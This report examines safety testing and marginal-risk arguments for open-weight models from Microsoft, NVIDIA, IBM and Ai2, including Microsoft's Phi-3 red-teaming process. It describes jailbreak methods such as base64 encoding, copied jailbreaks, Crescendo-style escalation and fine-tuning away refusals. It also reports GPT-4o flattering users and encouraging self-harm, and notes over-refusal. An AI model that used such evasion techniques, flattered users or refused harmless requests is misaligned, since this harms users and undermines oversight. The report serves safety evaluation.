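# Safety Testing and Documentation of Open-Weight Models from Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI

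## The four model families and what testing before release involves

Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publish open-weight language models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A language model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine which text the model produces. Microsoft's family is Phi, NVIDIA's is Nemotron, IBM's is Granite and Ai2's is OLMo. OLMo is also fully open, because Ai2 releases the training data, the code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights.

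Most of these models are second-tier, meaning clearly less capable than the best models available when they came out. The term isn't a judgment of quality, since a developer may have set out to build a small model that runs on a laptop. Being second-tier also doesn't settle how much safety testing a model needs. Testing is proportionate when its scope and rigour match the harm that the release could plausibly add. It is token when it doesn't measure the relevant risks, or when no result could have changed the release.

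### Why four organisations give models away

Microsoft uses its Phi models in both its cloud computing and Windows businesses. In December 2024, The Decoder reported that the company was offering Phi-4 through its Azure AI Foundry cloud platform first and planned to put it on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, afterwards. Smaller Phi models run inside Windows and the Edge browser, but both products are now moving to a successor called Aion Instruct. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) set out the Windows plan on 13 November 2026, and *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reported the release of the weights and the change in Edge six days later. Microsoft has been more guarded with its strongest in-house work, and its flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, went into private preview in June, according to *Build 2026* (Thurrott, 2026).

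NVIDIA sells the chips on which most AI runs. Its public reason for open models is that organisations can customise them with local data and run them on infrastructure they control (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). Much of that infrastructure contains NVIDIA chips, so free models probably help to sell hardware. The product range is consistent with this, since it includes a tiny Nemotron that NVIDIA designed for its own GeForce RTX graphics cards and Jetson embedded computers (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*).

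IBM's customers are mainly companies, and many would rather not send their documents to an outside service. The Developpez.com article *IBM lance Granite 4.2* presents the newest Granite language models as ones businesses can download, modify and host themselves without paying royalties.

Ai2 has a scientific motive. "We're not here to make profits," it wrote in November 2026, and it argued that open data and code let outside researchers find faults that a closed system would hide. But Ai2 depends on others for money and machines. Its *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA.

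### Releases from 2024 to December 2026

In the table, B stands for a billion parameters and M for a million. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW are all permissive licences, which allow commercial use and modification.

| Release | Date | Size | Licence | Published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | April 2024 | 3.8B | MIT | Technical report, model card |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 on Azure; January 2025 as a download | 14B | MIT | Technical report, model card, limited data summary |
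| Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | April 2025 | 14B | MIT | Technical report, model cards |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | March 2026 | 15B | Permissive | GitHub repository |
| Aion Instruct | November 2026 | 2.3B | MIT | Prompt guide; technical report promised |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340B | NVIDIA's own open licence | Technical report, reward model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30B | NVIDIA's own open licence | Technical report, training datasets and recipes |
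| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | By August 2026 | 30B | OpenMDW 1.1 | Model card |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt | October 2026 | 120B and 74B | OpenMDW 1.1 for Bolt | Datasets, including sets on safety and fairness |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Announced 1 December 2026, due early 2027 | – | – | – |
| Granite 3.0 | October 2024 | Up to 8B | Apache 2.0 | Technical report, model cards |
| Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | 3B to 32B | Apache 2.0 | Model cards |
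| Granite 4.2 | August 2026 | 3B, 8B and 30B | Apache 2.0 | Model cards |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1B and 7B | Apache 2.0 | Data, code, intermediate versions, paper |
| OLMo 2 | Late 2024; 32B in March 2025 | 7B, 13B and 32B | Apache 2.0 | Data, code, intermediate versions, paper |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7B and 32B | Apache 2.0 | Data, code, intermediate versions, technical report |
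| Olmicro | 30 November 2026 | 275M to 2.7B | Open; Apache 2.0 is usual for Ai2 | Data, code, 1,707 intermediate versions, test results |

The names invite one confusion: Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024, is an old model, and Nemotron 4 Super is the coming one.

The last column varies a good deal. For Phi-4, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) records preprints, a model card with the required information and a data summary that it rates as limited. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the whole training process, including a saved copy of the model for every 1,000 steps of most training runs. Outsiders can therefore check what an OLMo model was trained on, but for Phi they have only Microsoft's description. However, a developer can be open about its training data and still do little safety testing.

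Ai2's flagship family is now a year old. Ai2 presented it in *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and added the stronger 3.1 versions three weeks later. No Olmo 4 has followed, but *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a training system for "the next generation of Olmo" that can handle models in the trillion-parameter range, larger than any in the table.

### Whether "second-tier" still fits

The best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight models*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Hugging Face's estimate for autumn 2026 is two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. These figures describe only the leading open models. None of the four developers in this report made the leading open model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity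 ranking, which was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Phi, Granite and OLMo are second-tier models, and their developers mostly compare them with other small models. Ai2, for instance, compared its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, and said it had narrowed the gap but not closed it. Microsoft makes bolder comparisons. VentureBeat reported its claim that Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B matches or beats systems many times its size. That claim should be discounted a little, because The Decoder observed at the launch of Phi-4 that earlier Phi models had scored very well on benchmarks but proved less useful in practice.

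Nemotron is harder to classify. Dotson reported NVIDIA's statement that the 120-billion-parameter Super VL, the current flagship of the 3.5 series, is about as capable as the company's largest reasoning models at a fifth of their size. That comparison covers only NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA also promises "frontier accuracy" from Nemotron 4 Super on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out several steps with software tools, but nobody outside the company can test this until the weights are released. On present evidence the label still fits Nemotron, though by a smaller margin than for the other three families, and it may stop fitting in 2027.

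A model described as "behind the frontier" can no longer be assumed harmless, because the label only compares it with the best current models. A model that trails by a year has roughly the abilities that the best model had a year earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers showed that they could use GLM-5.3, a trailing model, to turn published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This does not establish a weaker release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible.

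### What happens between training and release

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. NVIDIA pretrained Super VL on about 26 trillion tokens, including a continued round of the same training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably and hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Some releases are base models, including Ai2's five Olmicro models. Testing how well these models refuse would measure a behavior that Ai2 never tried to train into them.

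Most releases go on to post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives those answers a higher probability. In symbols, for a prompt x and a model answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

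−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model finds the desired answer surprising. The same method teaches skills as well as manners. Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 16 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens those that score well, on only about 6,400 mathematics problems, according to VentureBeat.

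Copying good answers tells a model little about which of two plausible answers is better. Preference optimisation supplies that. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred, and training then shifts probability towards the preferred answer. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and minimises

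−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)]).

Here Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the frozen copy, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. If the preferred answer to a request for a poison recipe is a refusal, training makes the refusal more likely and the recipe less likely, though the knowledge behind the recipe may remain in the weights. Too many such pairs cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, because it resembles a harmful one.

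Benchmark tests come next, although developers also run them during training. A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for grading the answers, and the grader is often another language model. If 20 of 400 adversarial prompts produce a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 5%. This rate depends heavily on the test procedure, so the same rate from two developers can mean quite different things. For example, if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of succeeding at least once.

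Many safety benchmarks measure whether a model will help with something harmful, while capability tests measure whether it could, for example by scoring its knowledge of dangerous biology. For a hosted model with working safeguards, the safety benchmarks may be nearly enough. But users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so capability tests are more informative about the worst case.

A fixed list contains only the attacks its makers thought of. Red teaming is meant to find others. Testers try to make the model misbehave and change their approach when an attempt fails. They might disguise a request as fiction, spread it over several turns or switch languages. Some developers use their own staff, some hire outsiders, and some use another model to generate thousands of attacks. The findings are most useful when developers get them early enough to turn them into new training examples,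 after which the testers attack again.

A developer may add a guard model, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. IBM publishes a line of guard models called Granite Guardian, which appears beside the language models on its *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page. A guard model protects only applications whose builders install it, so test results for the main model and guard together apply to those applications, not to the main model when someone downloads it without the guard.

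After testing, the developer can release the model, train it further, withhold it, or offer it through a hosted service before publishing the weights. The law may also impose duties, often when training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) exceeds a threshold. For the tests to affect the release decision, the developer needs some idea beforehand of which results would stop the release. Otherwise, the scores inform users but don't constrain the developer.

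The public sees the test results in the model card, which also states the model's uses and limits. Cards vary widely in detail. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that cards often omit how much training data a developer filtered out for safety, which makes it hard to compare filtering across developers. When a card gives little detail, the developer may have done little testing or may have reported only some of it, and a reader usually can't tell which.

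### Why a release is final

The developer of a hosted model runs it on its own computers, so after release the developer can still see how people use it and can block an account, add a filter or withdraw a version. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because taking down its own copy would not have removed the copies on other people's machines.

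Microsoft's change of models in Edge can replace Phi-4-mini inside the browser, which Microsoft controls, but not the copy that a developer downloaded last year and built into something else.

The developer cannot monitor what happens to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can switch off an external filter or tamper with the model itself, for example by training it further until its safeguards weaken or vanish. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task sometimes weakens refusals too, even when nobody intends it. Copies can also change form as people redistribute them. For example, the company Unsloth distributes its own compressed files of NVIDIA's newest mid-sized model as *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

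A staged release, with limited access first and the weights later, gives the developer some time to learn from real use. Casper and colleagues recommend research into it. Phi-4 had a short staged release, but when Microsoft published the weights in January 2025, its engineer Shital Shah remarked that a few people had already uploaded "bootlegged" copies, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft makes Phi-4 model fully open source on Hugging Face*.

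Openness also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more closely than a hosted one. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. Such findings can help developers improve the next model and alert people who use the current one. However, while developers can fix a fault they catch before release with some retraining, a fault found later remains in every copy whose owner does not replace it.

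## The argument that less capable models need less testing

Since a developer cannot recall open weights, most of its safety work has to come before release. Developers of weaker models can give an argument for keeping that work short:

1. Developers should judge a release by the harm it adds, given what people can already do without it.
2. A model weaker than those already available adds little harm.
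3. The amount of testing should match the added harm.
4. Light testing is therefore enough for a weaker model.

Microsoft has published a similar argument. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) states that releasing the Phi-3 models "does not have a meaningful impact on marginal risk of ...", because larger models and other open information were already available. Microsoft did not conclude that light testing would be enough, and the paper describes several rounds of testing and retraining. But the paper gives no measurement to support its claim about marginal risk. It compares Phi-3 with open models from Google, Mistral and Meta on measures such as how often each produced harmful content or refused a request. Those comparisons don't show how much a model would help someone planning serious harm.

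### Judging a release by the harm it adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned marginal risk into a method for assessing open models. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Without that comparison, a demonstration that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen can mislead, because the model adds little if Wikipedia has the same information. The idea of marginal risk came from an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

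The method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, the risk that exists without open models, and society's existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Microsoft's statement would also fall short. It points to existing alternatives, but the Phi-3 paper only lists fraud, spam and malware as possible misuses and doesn't take any of them through the other steps.

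Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. In February 2024 they judged it low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused documented harm. The first judgment now looks outdated, because researchers have since built attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a developer can't reuse an old one for a new model without checking it.

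Some people reject marginal reasoning altogether. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and compares AI developers to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison fits some risks, but marginal reasoning can handle it. If a second laboratory opens with the same 1% chance, and the two fail independently, the monthly chance of a pandemic rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second laboratory's marginal risk is almost as large as the first one's, and an honest assessment would include it.

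Misuse of a model is often different, because a person who already has a good tool for a task may gain nothing from a worse one. So it is reasonable to judge a release by the harm it adds, as long as the developer asks whether the release duplicates an existing risk or adds a new one. The developer also needs to state the added harm in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

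### Whether the model is as weak as its developer thinks

A developer that justifies less testing by pointing to its model's low capability has to measure that capability, and the result depends heavily on the measure used. The figures below come from Epoch AI. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and the LMArena rating reflects which of two anonymous answers people prefer.

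| Model | Date | GPQA Diamond | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31.0% | 1,275 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49.0% | 1,343 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54.0% | 1,340 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 57.5% | 1,258 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 75.0% | 1,398 |

Phi-4 scored higher on the science questions than the best closed models of six months earlier, but lower on human preference than a version of GPT-4 that was a year and a half old. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the science score may overstate Phi-4's ability. That score is still relevant to chemistry and biology risks, though neither measure tests dangerous skills directly.

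A model's size can't safely replace measurements of its capabilities. The NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report from 2024, left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters because the presidential order that called for it did. The agency acknowledged this as a limitation, since better training can give a small model abilities that once required a larger one. Phi-3 Mini and many of the Granite and OLMo models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

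Open-weight developers also have to consider how others could modify the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging a model by the capability that a well-resourced user could extract through further training. A low score for the released version may only mean that the model refused to answer. However, they also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability less in smaller models, which supports the argument that those models need less testing.

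Tse and colleagues accept much of the argument for lighter testing. They write that releases well below the frontier warrant only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind their framework, makes GLM-5.3 and so has a commercial interest in rules for open models. Their position still depends on knowing how a model's capabilities compare with the frontier, and they add that most current evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

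### Which models to compare it with

The added harm also depends on the baseline with which the developer compares the release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Microsoft's Phi-3 statement uses the second kind, which is more lenient. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's later company policy, from February 2025, also counts "currently available open-weights models" among the alternatives.

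This lets developers use one another's releases to excuse their own. Microsoft could point to a Nemotron model, NVIDIA to a Granite model and IBM to the next Phi, and each would be right that its own release changed little. Suppose each release is allowed to raise the risk left by the previous one by up to 5%. After ten releases, the risk could reach 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level, although no single release added more than 5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparison with earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones if the total risk turns out to be too high. One careless developer can also weaken the standard for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another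 considers too dangerous to release.

The gradual build-up of risk across releases is less of a concern when a model really is weaker. If a model is worse than the best open model at every relevant skill, releasing it doesn't increase the most a misuser can do, no matter how many such models are released. This describes most Phi, Granite and OLMo models better than it describes the largest Nemotron models.

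Even then, a weaker model can add risk unless bad actors know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues set out these three conditions while discussing companies that lower their safeguards because a rival's are weak. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For instance, a small model with no working refusals could handle the one part of a job that a stronger hosted model declines. A person may also misuse the model already installed on a work computer without looking for a better one.

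### Small models on cheap devices

Microsoft promoted Phi-3-mini as small enough to run on a smartphone. Running it locally helps people with private documents or a poor connection, but it also means the developer can't see any misuse. Many of the "larger, advanced" models that Microsoft cited as alternatives don't fit on a phone, and some were available only through services whose operators could monitor users. Other models that run on a phone would be a fairer baseline for Phi-3-mini.

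Low cost also changes who can misuse a model. Tse and colleagues argue that well-resourced actors are the main misuse risk for the largest open models, because running and retraining those models takes substantial computing power and skill. A small model removes most of that barrier. Kapoor and colleagues examined fake sexual images made with image models, many of which could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. This is one reason the researchers thought stopping the models from spreading was infeasible. The example refutes the general claim that serious marginal risk comes only from the most capable systems, although a small language model may not lend itself to anything as damaging as these image generators.

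Cheap hardware now runs much better models than it did when Phi-3-mini came out in April 2024. In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. Another small model therefore probably adds less to what someone can do than Phi-3-mini did, at least for people who own such a card.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

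Kapoor and colleagues' definition covers intentional misuse but not harm to people who use a model in good faith and get biased treatment or bad advice. These harms depend less on what a model can do at its best than on how often it goes wrong and how many people rely on it.

In an example with invented numbers, a highly capable model has 100,000 users who each ask it 10 health questions a year, and it gives a dangerously wrong answer to 1 question in 10,000. A small model that comes with a popular browser has 50 million users who each ask the same number. Because it is less capable, it gives a dangerously wrong answer to 1 question in 2,000.

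| | Questions a year | Error rate | Dangerous answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, few users | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Small model, many users | 500 million | 1 in 2,000 | 250,000 |

If the small model were as accurate as the capable one, it would still give 50,000 dangerous answers. Most of the difference comes from the number of users, and the small model's lower accuracy adds to it. The problem remains even if we count only the dangerous answers that wouldn't have been given without the small model. If half of the questions would otherwise have gone to the better model, and nobody would have asked the rest, the better model would have given 25,000 dangerous answers, so the small model adds 225,000. This figure leaves out the benefit of the correct answers, which may well be larger than the harm, but a developer can't compare the two without measuring the error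 rate.

Williams and colleagues make the same point about accidents, including bad health advice and help with suicide attempts, which they expect to increase with the number of people exposed. This matters for Phi because Microsoft has built small Phi models into Windows and Edge. Haider and colleagues warn that Phi-3 may reinforce stereotypes, work worse in languages other than English and give unreliable legal or health advice, and they ask developers who build on it to run their own checks. Microsoft calls the marginal risk small because larger models exist elsewhere, but that does little to protect someone who takes bad advice from a Phi model.

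### What it means for testing to match the risk

The remaining premise, that testing should match the added harm, resembles proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits what regulators may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), published in *Science* in February, applies this principle to AI tests. Its lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper addresses what the EU may require from providers of the most advanced models, so the principle doesn't bind Ai2 or IBM when they decide how to test a small one. The paper is still the most careful account of what it could mean for testing to match harm.

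Under this principle a required test must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test provides enough information about the risk, and Mougan and colleagues offer four criteria for judging suitability. The test should be realistic, reflecting actual conditions of use. It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should also be specific to the risk and rigorous by the standards of measurement science. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be equally effective. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit, given the model's risk and the provider's means. For example, a demand that Microsoft could meet easily might be excessive for a non-profit institute.

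In practice, they suggest starting with an inexpensive test and moving to harder ones if the results warrant it. Their example is a malicious actor who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is an inexpensive test that points the model to the sections of code where the testers planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the testers may be able to stop there. If the model succeeds, that is only weak evidence that it would help real attackers, who get no such hints, so the testers would need a more realistic and expensive test such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

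This supports a modest version of the case for light testing. If a model is as weak as its developer believes, a cheap test can usually confirm it, and the developer may not need the expensive ones. The developer still needs to run the cheap test, because its result justifies skipping the others. The model must also fail because it lacks the capability, not because it refuses, since a user could train the refusal away. Mougan and colleagues also suggest treating open availability and the number of potential users as early signs of risk when no better estimate exists. A small open-weight model with wide distribution could therefore deserve more testing than its capability alone would suggest. They admit that no settled method yet exists for weighing a test's information against its burden, so developers will still have to rely on some judgment.

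### Relying on outsiders to find the flaws

A developer might also keep its own testing short because others will test the model once it is public. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, makes the general case for openness as a safety measure. Its signatories include Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, but not Ai2. The letter argues that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software, but it concedes that developers cannot control weights after release. Brookings' August commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that openness to scrutiny can lead to more secure systems, but accepts as fair the criticism that open-weight models lack the guardrails of closed ones.

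Outside scrutiny helps, but mostly after release. Tse and colleagues note that many computers install fixes to open-source software automatically, whereas fixes to open-weight models work only if the people who built on those models adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that available weights make outside evaluation possible but don't guarantee it. Researchers with limited time may well choose to study a famous model rather than the latest small Granite.

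Developers can get some of the benefit before they publish the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The open letter contains no argument for skipping this kind of staged release, and its signatories praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming.

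### Telling proportionate testing from token testing

The amount of testing is a poor guide. A single afternoon with a cheap screening test can be proportionate if the model fails it clearly and a success would have led to harder tests. Ten thousand prompts about rude language are token testing if the developer uses the results to dismiss a biological risk. The following questions help to distinguish the two:

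1. Which harms did the developer have in mind, and who would cause or suffer them? "Safety" in general is too vague to test.
2. Do the tests measure those harms? A science score, for example, says little about how a model treats people who ask for advice.
3. What is the baseline? It should have a date, and it should consist of things that the same people could actually use on the same kind of device.
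4. Did the testers try the model without its refusals? If they didn't, a low score on a dangerous task may not last long after release.
5. Could the model have done badly? A test that every comparable model passes tells the developer almost nothing.
6. Does the effort reflect the expected number of users as well as the model's capability? A model that ships inside a browser needs more checks for bad advice than one that a few hundred researchers will download.
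7. Which result would have delayed or changed the release, and did the developer decide on it before seeing the scores?

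## Microsoft's published account of safety training for Phi-3

Microsoft released the first Phi-3 model in April 2024 and explained its safety work most fully three months later, in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. Apart from a short claim about marginal risk, the paper describes only procedure and test scores. It covers Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). In August 2024, Microsoft extended the paper to cover the multilingual Phi-3.5 models.

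### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft calls its method a "break-fix" cycle, because one team tries to break the model and another retrains it to fix the faults. Each round has five stages:

1. Staff prepare safety training data. For Phi-3 they started from public datasets, had GPT-4 rewrite answers to improve them, and added in-house examples aimed at faults that the red team had reported.
2. They train the model on this data, mixed with ordinary examples, through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.
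3. They score each version on safety and general quality, and pick release candidates, meaning versions good enough to consider publishing.
4. The red team attacks the candidates.
5. Staff use the scores and the red team's findings to decide which weaknesses the next round of data should address.

For example, a candidate model might refuse a direct request for a phishing email but write one after a few friendly turns. The data staff would write similar conversations that end in a refusal, train the model on them, and check that it will still draft an honest email to a customer. The red team would then try again, perhaps in a new way.

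Microsoft repeated the cycle several times, though the paper doesn't give the number of rounds. It reports that repetition addressed many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. This is plausible, since developers can't write training examples for faults they haven't found. But the paper contains no results for a model that went through only one round, so it doesn't show how much the additional rounds helped.

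### The red team and its two kinds of attacker

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group, worked independently of the people who trained Phi-3. It looked for harmful content in areas such as current events, phishing and cybersecurity, bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. It chose these categories to fit a company-wide standard, so they did not necessarily match the topics in the training data. This is a strength of the process, because people who write both the training examples and the tests are likely to test what the training already covered.

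*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the red team only identifies risks, while other teams fix them and run the standard benchmarks. This separation has limits because all of these teams worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Neither paper says whether the red team could stop a release.

The red team imitated two kinds of adversary. A low-skilled adversary is an ordinary chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content. An intermediate adversary tries to get around the model's safeguards.

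| | Single prompt | Conversation (five or eight turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Asks for harmful content directly, in English | GPT-4 plays the attacker and keeps asking |
| Intermediate adversary | Disguises the same requests with simple encodings, or wraps them in jailbreaks copied from the internet | Gets the model to say "yes" to several prompts before the harmful one, or starts with innocent questions and escalates |

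A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The encodings included base64, which turns text into characters that look meaningless but are easy to decode. The red team carried out the gradual escalation by hand, following a published attack called Crescendo.

The red team used its own software, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, for much of the rest. *PyRIT* (2024) describes a framework that works with any model, and reports that the red team had used it in more than 100 operations, including the Phi-3 release. The software can write prompts, convert them into encodings or jailbreaks, use an attacking model to carry on a whole conversation, and score the replies, so a small team can try far more attacks than it could write by hand.

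Automated scoring makes mistakes, so the red team checked the scores by hand and corrected them where necessary. Microsoft doesn't report how many scores the team changed, so readers can't use that number to judge how far to trust the automated scoring elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that language models grade well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where only experts can judge the replies accurately. The Phi-3 tests covered cybersecurity, but the paper doesn't say whether a security expert checked those replies.

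The red team also ran the same attacks on three other open-weight models, Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, to compare their risk with Phi-3's. Microsoft didn't publish the results. Those results would have been more direct evidence for its claim about marginal risk than anything in the paper, at least for offensive content and simple attacks.

### Scores on Microsoft's internal benchmark

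The first scores in the paper come from a separate automated system. GPT-4 plays a user who tries to draw bad answers from the model over several turns, and GPT-4 then grades the answers. In one scenario, it measures ungroundedness, how far an answer departs from the information in the prompt, from 0 (fully grounded) to 4. In the other four, it grades severity from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The defect rate is the share of samples at or above a chosen severity. Lower is better for every score in the table.

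| | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungroundedness (0–4) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Third-party content, severity 1+ | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful content, severity 3+ | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarising harmful content, severity 3+ | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
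| Jailbreak, severity 1+ | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

Microsoft concludes that the Phi-3 models did about as well as the others or better in all five scenarios. That is roughly right, though Llama 3 had a lower defect rate than every Phi-3 model when summarising harmful content, and it stayed much closer to the prompt than Phi-3-mini did. The second row covers third-party protected material. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), published at the April release, labelled this row "intellectual property". Phi-3-mini did no better here than the older Phi-2, so several rounds of safety training seem to have done little to fix this fault.

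Microsoft doesn't give the number of conversations behind the table, so small differences in it may be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations per model, for instance, chance could easily move a 12% defect rate by two percentage points in either direction, which is more than the gap between Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 on jailbreaks.

The grader could also distort the comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time and a judge grades both with 80% accuracy. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. All six authors work at Microsoft, and two had helped to build the measurement system that the Phi-3 team used. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when judging. GPT-4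 wrote some of the answers in Phi-3's training data and later graded Phi-3, so it may have been too lenient towards answers in a familiar style. The Phi-3 paper doesn't provide enough information to tell whether this effect existed or how large it was.

### XSTest and the cost of refusing

A model could get an excellent safety score by refusing everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for unnecessary refusals with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, whose words or topics might trigger a refusal. One asks how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and others ask about historical atrocities or use phrases such as "killing time". Another 200 prompts look similar but ask for something that most general-purpose models should refuse.

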